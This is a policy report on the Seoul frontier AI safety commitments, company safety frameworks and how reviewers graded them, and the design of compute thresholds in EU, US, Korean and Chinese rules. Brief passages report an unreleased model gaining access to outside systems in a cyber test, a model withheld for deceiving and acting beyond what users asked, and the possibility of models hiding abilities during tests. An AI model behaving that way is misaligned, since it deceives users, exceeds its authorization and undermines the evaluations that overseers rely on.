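AGORA's archived copy of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists the first 16 signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). Four more, 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia, had joined by February 2025, when the UK government last added names to its official page (2024).

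The commitments have three intended outcomes:

- **Managing risk.** Companies assess the risks of their frontier models before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, and explain how they will stay below them.
- **Accountability.** They assign people and enough resources to carry this out.
- **Transparency.** They publish how they are doing it and explain what part outsiders play, but may withhold details that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information.

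Each company also agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The framework would set out the company's thresholds and procedures.

In their strongest promise, signatories commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep its risks below their thresholds. This goes further than the EU's Article 55 or the three state laws.

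Each company chooses its own thresholds, but should take advice from "trusted actors", including its home government where appropriate. It should be possible to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, though the commitments give no numbers. A company can define its thresholds by a model's capabilities, its estimated risk, the safeguards in place or how people will use it. Two companies with identical models could therefore both meet the commitments even if one stopped and the other continued.

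The Seoul commitments set no compute threshold. They apply to general-purpose models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones. This test is close to the EU's test for systemic risk, but each signatory decides whether its own models meet it. A company well behind the leaders could sign and then conclude that none of its models was covered. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of China's leading developers, did not sign.

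### From a threshold to a stop

Suppose Tamarack, the imaginary Canadian developer, signs. It decides that any model able to help a person with basic training make a known pathogen must have safeguards that reliably prevent it from doing so. It tests each new model for that ability and, if a model has it, checks whether the safeguards are good enough. If they are not, and Tamarack cannot improve them enough, it must stop developing the model and not release it.

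Tamarack would stop only if all five steps worked: setting the threshold, testing, recognizing that the model has crossed the threshold, judging the safeguards and stopping. If each step worked four times out of five, independently of the others, Tamarack would stop in only about a third of the cases in which it should.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI examined the frameworks of 12 signatories and found weaknesses at each step. Many thresholds were vague; companies referred to "meaningful uplift", for instance, without specifying how much help from a model counts as meaningful. OpenAI had one of the few measurable thresholds, which defined self-improving AI as a full generation of progress in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months.

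A company can also remove a threshold that its model has crossed. xAI's draft framework of February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released that July, exceeded those for cyberattacks, and xAI omitted the thresholds from the final framework, which it published in August.

Companies have to test models often enough to detect a dangerous ability before the model is widely used. Naver promised tests every three months or whenever performance increased sixfold, but seven of the 12 companies said little or nothing about how often they would test. A model might also hide its abilities during a test. Outside evaluators could give a second opinion, but none of the companies promised to let them report their findings without interference.

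The safeguards are even harder to judge against a standard. No company gave a measurable target for its protections against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks, so someone at the company, usually a senior executive, has to decide whether they are adequate. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the company's leaders can decide without it and can accept whatever risk remains. The board can reverse their decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer had the final say under the May 2025 policy. Naver was unusual in leaving the final decision to its board or the board's risk committee.

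Most promises to stop were also weak. xAI, for example, wrote only that it "may" temporarily shut down a system whose risks were "material and unjustifiable". OpenAI went further, promising to "halt further development" of a model that reached its highest risk level, Critical, until it had adequate safeguards.

At every step, Tamarack's executives would be judging whether their own company should give up revenue, usually with no outsider able to overrule them. California's fines for breaking a framework are small and add little pressure.

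### Who published a framework, and how reviewers graded them

*Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, names 12 signatories that have published frameworks. Six others had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu (now Z.ai). IBM had summarized its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also counts IBM and Samsung as failures, bringing the total to eight of the 20 signatories, including all three Chinese companies. Mistral and Z.ai still had no published framework in the summer of 2026, more than a year after the deadline.

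Stelling and colleagues scored the 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analyzing them, reducing them and governing the whole process. One researcher scored each area, and two others reviewed all the scores for consistency. The table shows each framework's overall score and its score for the company's policy on stopping. The last column shows how the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded companies' safety frameworks in July 2026.

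| Company | Overall score, 2025 | Stopping policy, 2025 | Framework grade, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 50% | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | 50% | C+ |
| G42 | 24% | 25% or less | Not graded |
| Meta | 21% | 50% | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 25% or less | C |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% or less | Not graded |
| Amazon | 18% | 25% or less | Not graded |
| xAI | 16% | 50% | D |
| Nvidia | 16% | 25% or less | Not graded |
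| Magic | 11% | 25% or less | Not graded |
| Naver | 10% | 25% or less | Not graded |
| Cohere | 8% | 25% or less | Not graded |

The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard, since aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their methods. But a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, three times the median of 18 percent. Most companies could therefore have promised much more by adopting existing practices.

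These scores measure what companies wrote down, so a careful company that publishes little would score badly, and one that breaks its promises could score well. xAI, for example, had promised to share its test results but released Grok 4 without the usual report on them. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, which ranked third.

The Future of Life Institute used a broader method. Seven outside experts used public evidence and a survey to grade nine companies on 37 indicators, four of them about safety frameworks. Overall, Anthropic received a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C. Mistral and xAI, both signatories, failed, as did DeepSeek. The grades cover events up to June 3, 2026, including Anthropic's policy changes earlier that year.

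Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Mistral, which did not answer the survey, told Axios that the index penalizes companies whose models anyone can download and modify. An unusually strict panel could explain the low grades, but not why Anthropic and OpenAI also came first under SaferAI's quite different method. CSIS reports that a third assessment, Project Midas's Seoul Commitment Tracker, gave Anthropic a B- and the other leading developers a C or worse.

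### Clauses that depend on rivals

Some frameworks let a company take weaker precautions if a competitor has done so. Under Anthropic's May 2025 policy, the company "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer built a model with dangerous capabilities but without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic reasoned that its own model would then add little risk. OpenAI's framework also let the company judge its safeguards by comparison with competitors'. According to Stelling and colleagues, Google DeepMind added a similar provision in 2025, which let the company justify releasing a model by how little risk the model added relative to competitors' models.

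Meta's threshold applied only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. If another company had already released a model with the same dangerous ability, Meta's promise to stop would not apply. A developer behind the leaders might therefore never reach its own threshold.

There is a reasonable argument for such clauses. If criminals can already download a model that helps them build a weapon, Tamarack prevents little harm by withholding an equivalent one, and it would still lose customers to the less careful company. The Frontier Model Forum similarly warned in 2025 that fixed thresholds could put careful developers at a disadvantage.

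But small increases in risk can add up. For example, the first model without safeguards might raise the yearly chance of a catastrophe by 1 percentage point, and each later one by only 0.1 points, because criminals already have the first. Tamarack looks only at its own 0.1 points and relaxes its safeguards. If ten companies do the same, each is right that its own contribution is small, but together they add another percentage point, which doubles the increase in risk from the first model.

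Under these clauses, a release by the least careful developer could also give all the others grounds to relax their safeguards, even if that developer never signed the commitments. Each company judges for itself whether a rival's model is comparable and whether its safeguards are worse, often without knowing exactly what those safeguards are. Once one company relaxes its safeguards, others can cite its decision as well as the original release.

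However, the clauses change nothing as long as nobody releases a dangerous model without safeguards. They could even help companies make stronger promises, because a company may be more willing to adopt a burdensome rule if it knows it won't have to follow it alone. Stelling and colleagues suggest that some form of coordination may be needed to keep companies from lowering their standards together.

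### How Anthropic and OpenAI changed their policies

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023, eight months before the Seoul summit. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development and release if its models would reach the next level of danger before it could put adequate protections in place. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic's safety work fell behind.

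In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced its promise to pause unilaterally with a commitment to match its competitors' safety efforts. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic (2026) presented the revision as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. The new policy includes regular risk reports and rules for their external review.

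Critics disagreed about how much had changed. In the LessWrong forum discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter argued that the old policy had read as an unconditional promise, so making it depend on competitors was a massive change. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic was giving up on hard commitments, but he preferred that it do so openly rather than quietly break its promise later.

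Anthropic's old promise to pause was already weaker than it looked, because under the May 2025 version the company could have avoided a pause by lowering its required safeguards, though only after a rival's release. Anthropic would still have had to pause if it was the first to reach a dangerous level without adequate protection. A pause would do the most good in that case, because nobody else would yet have such a model.

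METR's *Published company policies* lists four versions of Anthropic's policy between September 2023 and May 2025 and another five in 2026. The latest, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on July 8 and has an appendix titled "Commitments Related to Competitors". The Seoul text allows such changes if a company explains them publicly. Stelling and colleagues credit Anthropic with explaining version 3.0 at length, unlike xAI and Google DeepMind, which weakened parts of their frameworks in 2025 without clear justification.

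The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own while publicly calling for a pause. Some did so by making the promise depend on competitors. The institute advised Anthropic to restore its old commitment and OpenAI to stop its leaders from overriding the Safety Advisory Group.

OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework contains the company's own risk levels and rules for stopping. On May 28, 2026, OpenAI (2026) added the *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it complies with California and EU laws, and this framework uses the compute thresholds in those laws. Because the Preparedness Framework does not depend on these thresholds, OpenAI can apply its own safety rules to a model too small for the laws to cover, but those rules remain voluntary.

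OpenAI announced further changes on August 18, after an unreleased model gained access to outside systems during a cyber test. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company tightened restrictions on its research systems, began revising its safety rules again, and paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards.

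Of these cases, that pause came closest to the full chain because it delayed training as well as release, but it did not halt all further development. In September, OpenAI released three new models, GPT-6 Astra, Sol and Luna.

### OpenAI withholds GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release an improved model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. On September 28, 2026, it confirmed a Wall Street Journal report that it had canceled the release. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it did so because the model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what users had asked without checking with them first (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

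According to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), people had expected GPT-6.1 Astra to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. This made its faults more serious, because a user who leaves the model to work alone might miss an unauthorized action that a person supervising every step might notice.

The decision is good evidence that a company will sometimes hold back a finished model without waiting for its rivals. It also shows that safety tests can change a commercial decision without a government order. But Jain's reasons concerned how the model behaved, while the Seoul thresholds mainly concern the severe harm a model could cause. OpenAI also kept its place in the market, since it had released GPT-6 Astra only weeks earlier.

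OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November (Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, November 2026), so customers waited at most two months longer than planned for a better model. OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that its stricter safety requirements were slowing its releases. It has also promised to argue for international rules on when and how development should slow or stop.

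### Anthropic reaches a threshold

Anthropic's policy includes a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Such a speedup is dangerous because new abilities could appear faster than a company can test them or build safeguards. Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects a large enough speedup.

On November 5, 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic*, based partly on internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the gain probably came from AI helping with the research. In a separate review, it concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

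Five days later, in an amended filing for its planned sale of shares, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that METR's findings influenced the decision. Anthropic deserves some credit for the early warning, because a company that waited for conclusive evidence might recognize the danger only after the acceleration was well under way.

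With the announcement, Anthropic had completed the first three steps of the chain: it had set a threshold, assessed its progress and concluded that it had reached the threshold. It had introduced two models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the day before the filing, and Fable 5.2 was still publicly available in December. Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic would have had to pause if its safeguards were inadequate for the new level. Version 3.0 dropped that promise, so reaching a threshold no longer commits the company to stop on its own.

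## How many developers the thresholds catch, and whether they are the right ones

By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models that it believed were trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's threshold for systemic risk. They came from only 12 developers, because a leading company may release several such models a year.

| Country | Developers (number of models) | Models | Highest estimate (FLOP) |
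|---|---|---|---|
| United States | OpenAI (8), Google DeepMind (6), Anthropic (5), Inflection AI (2), Meta (2), xAI (2), Nvidia (1) | 26 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ |
| China | Zhipu, now Z.ai (2), ByteDance (1), Huawei (1) | 4 | 3.6 × 10²⁵ |
| France | Mistral AI (2) | 2 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Saudi Arabia | Aramco (1) | 1 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |

The table lists Google DeepMind, which is based in London, as American because Google owns it. Reports from the spring of 2026 gave totals ranging from 12 to more than 30, perhaps because some counted developers and others counted models.

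Only two models on the list, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, have estimates above 10²⁶, the threshold in California, New York and Illinois. Grok 4, released in July 2025, makes three. The true number could be higher, since eight of the 33 models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, have no numerical estimate. It could also be lower, since Epoch AI estimates 1.5 × 10²⁶ for Opus 4 but considers anything from 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ likely.

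The count at 10²⁵ is uncertain too. Six of the models have estimates between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10²⁵, and Epoch AI lists another 22 that are probably below the threshold but might not be. When a developer discloses too little, Epoch AI infers a model's compute from its benchmark scores. It tested this method on models whose compute it knew, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For example, training Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but the method gave 1.5 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold.

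China's share of models shrinks as the threshold rises. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, last updated in September 2025, attributes a quarter of known models above 10²³ FLOP to Chinese developers. At 10²⁵ their share is 12 percent, and no Chinese model has a public estimate above 10²⁶. The same page reports that developers announced roughly two models above 10²⁵ a month during 2024. If that pace continued, the total above 10²⁵ would have reached about 45 by the end of 2025 and would be close to 70 now.

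### Forecasts to 2028

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how these numbers would grow. They started with all the compute that AI companies use and divided it up in three steps:

1. Total AI compute grows about 4.1-fold a year. This is a weighted average of two rates. A detailed projection of chip supply and use gives 3.4-fold growth and gets three-quarters of the weight, while the trend in training compute from 2017 to 2023 gives 6.3-fold growth.
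2. Companies spend 40 percent of this compute on training the models they release in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to experiments and to running models for users.
3. The largest run takes between 5 and 50 percent of each year's training compute, and smaller runs follow the pattern of 2017 to 2023. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest took 90 percent of the total.

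The number of developers that can match the largest training run depends heavily on how much of the year's training compute that run uses. If it uses half, at most one other developer can match it. If it uses 5 percent, there is enough compute for 20 runs of that size.

Kumar and Manning ran the calculation 1,000 times with different values. The table gives the median result, followed by the range that contains the middle 90 percent. The first three columns are running totals, and the last counts only the models released that year.

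| End of year | Above 10²⁵ | Above 10²⁶ | Above 10²⁷ | New models within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 (0–0) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) | 15 (7–35) |

Kumar and Manning checked their method by applying it to 2020 through 2023, and every observed count fell within the range it gave. This supports the method less strongly than they believe, because they had fitted it to data from the same years. For 2024, they forecast 23 models above 10²⁵, and Epoch AI found 24. This is a slightly better test, though they had set the size of that year's largest run to its known value.

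In May 2025, Epoch AI separately projected around 30 notable models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. The 2030 figure would be 61 if investment stalled and 528 if it boomed. The 2027 projection is close to Kumar and Manning's, but both use Epoch AI's database, so an error there would affect both.

Publicly known growth above 10²⁶ FLOP seems to have been slower than either forecast. The three known models are at the bottom of Kumar and Manning's range for the end of 2025. If the largest runs had kept growing fivefold a year, one of about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP would have followed Grok 4 by now, yet Epoch AI still lists Grok 4 as the largest known run. Either growth has slowed or developers no longer disclose enough for outsiders to estimate their largest runs. Reduced disclosure is probably at least part of the explanation, because so many of the newest models on Epoch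 AI's list already lacked a compute figure in 2025.

None of these totals equals the number of models whose providers have duties under a law. The EU does not regulate a model offered only in China, for example, and the forecasts leave out companies that become providers by substantially modifying someone else's model.

### The EU reviews its threshold

The EU's threshold dates from 2023, when GPT-4 was the largest known model. The biggest data center in Epoch AI's records, which Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100 chips. At 40 percent utilization, it could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in about ten hours and 10²⁶ in about four days.

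The European Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, which it adopts itself and which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object. The AI Act requires it to update the threshold when necessary to keep up with the technology. In 2025, according to Pinsent Masons' *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review*, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier gave two reasons to reconsider it: developers had probably trained large numbers of models above the threshold, and DeepSeek had shown that "frontier capabilities can also be reached with less compute". He added that benchmarks and other indicators of capability should supplement the threshold.

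Regnier's two reasons support opposite changes to the threshold. The Commission should raise it if too many models are above it, but lower it or rely on something else if a model as good as DeepSeek's is below it. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, noted that a higher threshold would suit the Commission's wider effort to cut red tape.

France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). France had an obvious interest, since the French company Mistral is the only EU developer on Epoch AI's list. Its two listed models, estimated at 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would have fallen below a threshold of 3 × 10²⁵. Germany had no developer on the list. Researchers, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also supported a revision. According to *Hardware-Level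 Governance of AI Compute*, Erben and colleagues recommended a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP with a periodic review.

In mid-2025, raising the threshold tenfold to 10²⁶ would have excluded 23 of the 25 listed models with numerical estimates, including every such model from OpenAI, Meta, Google, Mistral and the three Chinese companies. The companies still above the threshold might have been xAI and perhaps Anthropic, plus any whose undisclosed figures were high enough. The effect would probably be smaller now, because the leading companies have had more than a year to train larger models, but the public estimates are too incomplete to confirm this.

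The Commission intended to brief member states on its plans in September 2025. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported that it still had not committed to a change by the following April. He expected tens of models to pass 10²⁵ within months, and described the decision as a choice between keeping up with the market and giving companies predictable rules. The threshold was still 10²⁵ when enforcement began in August 2026, and the Commission described it as under review.

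### Fixed, rising and relative thresholds

A fixed threshold is the easiest to plan for, but it catches more models every year. In Kumar and Manning's median forecast, developers release 32 new models above 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026, 40 in 2027 and 48 in 2028. A regulator would need more staff each year to give every model the same attention.

Raising the threshold tenfold would delay growth in the number of covered models by about two years. The median forecast has 77 models above 10²⁵ and 24 above 10²⁶ at the end of 2026, but 81 above 10²⁶ by the end of 2028. To keep pace with fivefold annual growth in the largest training runs, a regulator would have to raise the threshold tenfold about every 17 months. The EU's review has already taken more than a year without producing a new threshold, and in California any change requires a new bill.

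A third option is to define the threshold relative to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning describe a version in which a regulator covers every model trained over the next three months with at least a tenth of the compute used for the largest existing model. Their median forecast is that this would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models each year through 2028, though the uncertainty is still large, with a range of 6 to 35 over the whole period.

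This version only works if the regulator knows the size of the largest run. With Grok 4 as the reference, the threshold would be 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If a developer then disclosed a run of 5 × 10²⁷, the threshold would rise to 5 × 10²⁶, and a new model the size of Grok-3 would be exempt even though it would be no safer than before. One company's very large training run would also relieve its smaller rivals of their duties, at a time they could not predict.

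The best design depends on the threshold's purpose. If it is meant to catch models with a particular dangerous ability, it has to fall over time, because better training methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of two to six each year. At a threefold rate, an ability that took 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023 would take only about 4 × 10²³ in 2026, so the threshold would have to fall by two-thirds each year. A threshold for watching the few leading companies has to rise about fivefold each year, so a fixed number doesn't suit either purpose.

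The AI Act leans toward the second purpose, because it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. That supports raising the threshold, provided the Commission is willing to designate dangerous models below it. Without such designations, some models with well-understood dangers would no longer receive any extra scrutiny.

### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 22, 2026, also uses a compute threshold, which its enforcement decree sets at 10²⁶ FLOP. The decree also takes into account how advanced a system is and how serious its risks are. Companies whose systems qualify must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, monitor and respond to safety incidents, and report the results to the science ministry. The Act's maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government promised not to impose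 fines for at least the first year. Epoch AI's list contains no Korean model even at 10²⁵ FLOP, so the threshold was likely to affect foreign companies first.

China has no compute threshold. Under rules on generative AI that took effect in August 2023, a company must file with the authorities before it offers the public a service that could influence public opinion or mobilize people. It must also carry out a security assessment, which mostly covers the service's output, including any politically forbidden content. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, counted 302 registered services at the end of 2024. Epoch AI's list has four Chinese models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

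China's filing requirement covers DeepSeek and Alibaba, which a threshold of 10²⁵ might miss, along with hundreds of services far from the frontier. It also gives the regulator a named contact for each one. But it applies only to public releases in China, so a company that trains an extremely capable model and uses it only for its own research does not have to file. The EU and Californian rules can apply before release. The Chinese system therefore works well for controlling what chatbots tell the public but is poor at identifying who is building the most powerful models.

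### Why compute predicts less than it used to

When OpenAI released GPT-4, a model's training compute was a fair guide to how it would compare with other models from the same year. Four developments have since made compute a less reliable guide.

The oldest is the improvement in training methods. Inflection AI said it trained Inflection-2.5 with 40 percent of GPT-4's compute. The model beat its predecessor, Inflection-2, on a range of benchmarks, even though Epoch AI assumes that both took about 10²⁵ FLOP to train. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, was larger than any earlier OpenAI model with a published estimate, yet many people found it disappointing. Two months later OpenAI released GPT-4.1, which Epoch AI judged to perform better. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes reports from autumn 2024 that companies were no longer gaining enough from larger pre-training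 runs to justify the cost, though it argues that the race to scale up was not over.

Reinforcement learning has had a larger effect on reasoning. DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that applying it directly to the pre-trained version of DeepSeek-V3 raised the model's score on a difficult American high-school mathematics competition from 15.6 to 71 percent. Total compute for R1, the finished reasoning model, would have been less than half of the EU's threshold, even with post-training, which took about a fifth of the compute budget.

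Some of this gain came from inference compute, because the trained model wrote much longer solutions. DeepSeek found that when the model answered each question 64 times and gave its most common answer, the score rose again, from 71 to 86.7 percent, without further training. A company or a user can decide to use more inference compute in this way long after the developer has calculated the training compute. The price of running a language model at a given level of performance has also fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level, according to Epoch AI.

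DeepSeek also tried distillation, training a version of Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on R1's answers. This smaller model scored 72.6 percent on the same competition. A Qwen model of the same size that DeepSeek trained with large-scale reinforcement learning instead scored only 47 percent. The better result depended on a stronger model having first learned to reason.

These results concern mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works especially well. They do not show equal gains in other fields, such as laboratory biology. The competition has only 30 questions a year, so small differences in score mean little, but the differences here are large. A regulator that knew only V3's training compute could not have predicted them.

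### Hooker against Heim and Koessler

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, published the best-known critique of compute thresholds in 2024. She argued, as *Beyond Training* summarizes it, that the risk that comes with a given amount of compute keeps changing, and that more compute does not always mean more risk. She also objected that thresholds ignore techniques that improve a model after training, and concluded that thresholds were shortsighted. If governments used them anyway, she wanted them to be updated as the field changed and to include other indicators of risk.

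Heim and Koessler accept much of this, since they defend compute only as a first filter before closer testing. Kumar and Manning take the same view.

It is acceptable for a first filter to catch harmless models, since later tests will clear them, but it must not miss many dangerous ones, because nobody will test those at all. The two sides therefore disagree mostly about how often a compute threshold misses a dangerous model.

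Bommasani and colleagues' report to California's governor offers a rough check on whether the threshold catches the right developers. It names eight examples of frontier models as of March 2025, each from a different company. Five of the companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) are on Epoch AI's list of developers above 10²⁵. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Tencent are not, although some of their models may be among the 22 uncertain cases. The list also includes Aramco, Inflection AI and Nvidia, which few people would have named among the leaders in 2025.

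Eight examples are a small sample, and the comparison is biased towards compute in one respect. Epoch AI inferred the compute of several models from their benchmark scores, so those models are on the list partly because they scored well. Even so, missing three of the eight companies is a poor result for a first filter. All three are Chinese, and DeepSeek and Alibaba let anyone download many of their models.

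The evidence from 2025 mostly supported Hooker. DeepSeek's results in particular, which came only six months after her paper, supported her argument that compute is an unstable measure. Epoch AI also stopped inferring compute from the scores of reasoning models such as o1, because the relationship between scores and compute may be different for those models.

Later evidence supports Heim and Koessler more, at least if the aim is to identify companies. In the summer of 2026, the US government restricted models from Anthropic and OpenAI because of the models' capabilities, without using a compute threshold. Both companies had been above the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold since at least early 2024. Compute has also become more concentrated. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Better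 methods let smaller companies catch up with last year's models, but the leaders use the same methods with far more compute.

Compute is therefore still a reasonable guide to which companies are likely to reach a new ability first, but a poor guide to the models that follow a year or two later. A lower threshold would miss fewer of these models. For instance, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5 72B were both above 10²⁴ FLOP. But by the end of 2023, 19 known models were already above 10²⁴, compared with only four above 10²⁵. Rules with a threshold that low would have to be light enough for a much larger group of companies.

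The draft of the California report drew more than 60 responses. Among the respondents who discussed compute thresholds, some called them useful and necessary and others wanted the report to reject them more strongly, but all agreed that the thresholds had significant flaws.

### Capability tests, users and spending

Bommasani and colleagues recommend choosing a measure that fits the purpose of the rule. A rule meant to protect startups could use revenue or the number of employees, while one meant to prevent misuse should use what a model can do.

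Capability tests are the best basis for most safety rules. American law regulates lead in children's products in this way, with a laboratory measuring the lead directly rather than inferring it from the price or the size of the factory. A capability test could have covered DeepSeek's R1 and exempted Aramco's model. The cyber benchmark in the US executive order of June 2026 is an official attempt at such a test.

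Most of the dangers have no agreed test, and Bommasani and colleagues say it is still an open question which evaluations are trustworthy enough. A general test may also miss a specialized model. *Frontier AI Auditing* points out that a model trained on a certain kind of data might be dangerous in one area and score badly everywhere else. It suggests using one test for general ability and others for particular risks, so that a high score on any of them would meet the threshold. It also proposes letting technically knowledgeable officials grant quick exemptions, so that a low threshold would not burden harmless models for long. Both ideas are sensible, but they need skilled staff, and testing still comes too late to protect a model from theft during training.

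The number of users measures how much of society a model could affect. It suits rules about manipulation, bias or dependence on one provider, where the harm grows with use. It works badly for weapons or cyberattacks, because one user may be enough to cause the harm. It also leaves out a company's internal models, which have no outside users, and much of the use of open-weight models. The EU uses the number of users as one of several criteria for designation.

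A spending test depends less on training methods than a compute threshold does, but the rule has to say which spending counts. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle are among the five companies that hold most of the world's AI compute, but they rent much of theirs to others and have no model on Epoch AI's list. A threshold based on the chips a company owns would cover them and could miss Anthropic, which relies heavily on Amazon's data centers. A better test would count what a company spends on developing its own models, as Ball and Ramakrishnan suggested for rules that target companies.

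Even then, a spending threshold would not reliably cover companies like DeepSeek. The company put the cost of V3's final training run at about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. The $100 million threshold in California's vetoed bill was nearly 18 times that. A threshold low enough to include such a developer would also cover many businesses that spend the same amount on ordinary software with some AI in it. Bommasani and colleagues similarly object that general measures of company size can include big firms that are only experimenting with AI and miss small ones with influential models.

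## How developers and critics contest a designation

A company designated for extra duties can argue that the law does not cover it, that covering it is unfair, or that whoever designated it had an improper motive. No court has yet ruled on a systemic-risk decision under the EU AI Act, but companies have challenged similar decisions under two older EU laws. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) imposes competition duties on "gatekeepers", large companies that other businesses depend on to reach customers. The Digital Services Act (DSA) gives very large online platforms duties to protect the public. Both laws use numerical thresholds, and the DMA's rules for rebutting a presumption have almost the same wording as those in the AI Act.

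### ByteDance and the burden of proof

A gatekeeper must have a significant impact on the EU market, run a service that is an important gateway between businesses and consumers, and hold an entrenched position. The Commission presumes that a company meets all three conditions if it has either a market value of at least €75 billion or annual EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion, and also runs a service that has had 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users in the EU for three years.

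ByteDance, which owns TikTok, easily passed these thresholds, with 125 million EU users in 2022. It sued after the Commission designated it in September 2023, arguing that its market value came mostly from China, that many TikTok users also used rival apps, and that it was a challenger to Meta and Alphabet. The EU's General Court dismissed the case in July 2024. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press summary, *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-1077/23* (2024), TikTok had quickly grown to half the size of Facebook and of Instagram, so it was no longer just a challenger.

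Under the full ruling, the General Court of the European Union's *Judgment of the General Court* (2024), a company's arguments must show "with a high degree of plausibility" that the presumption is wrong, and raising doubts is not enough. The arguments do not have to be expressed in figures, but they must relate directly to the presumption. The court therefore upheld the Commission's refusal to consider whether the designation defeated the law's purpose or placed too heavy a burden on ByteDance.

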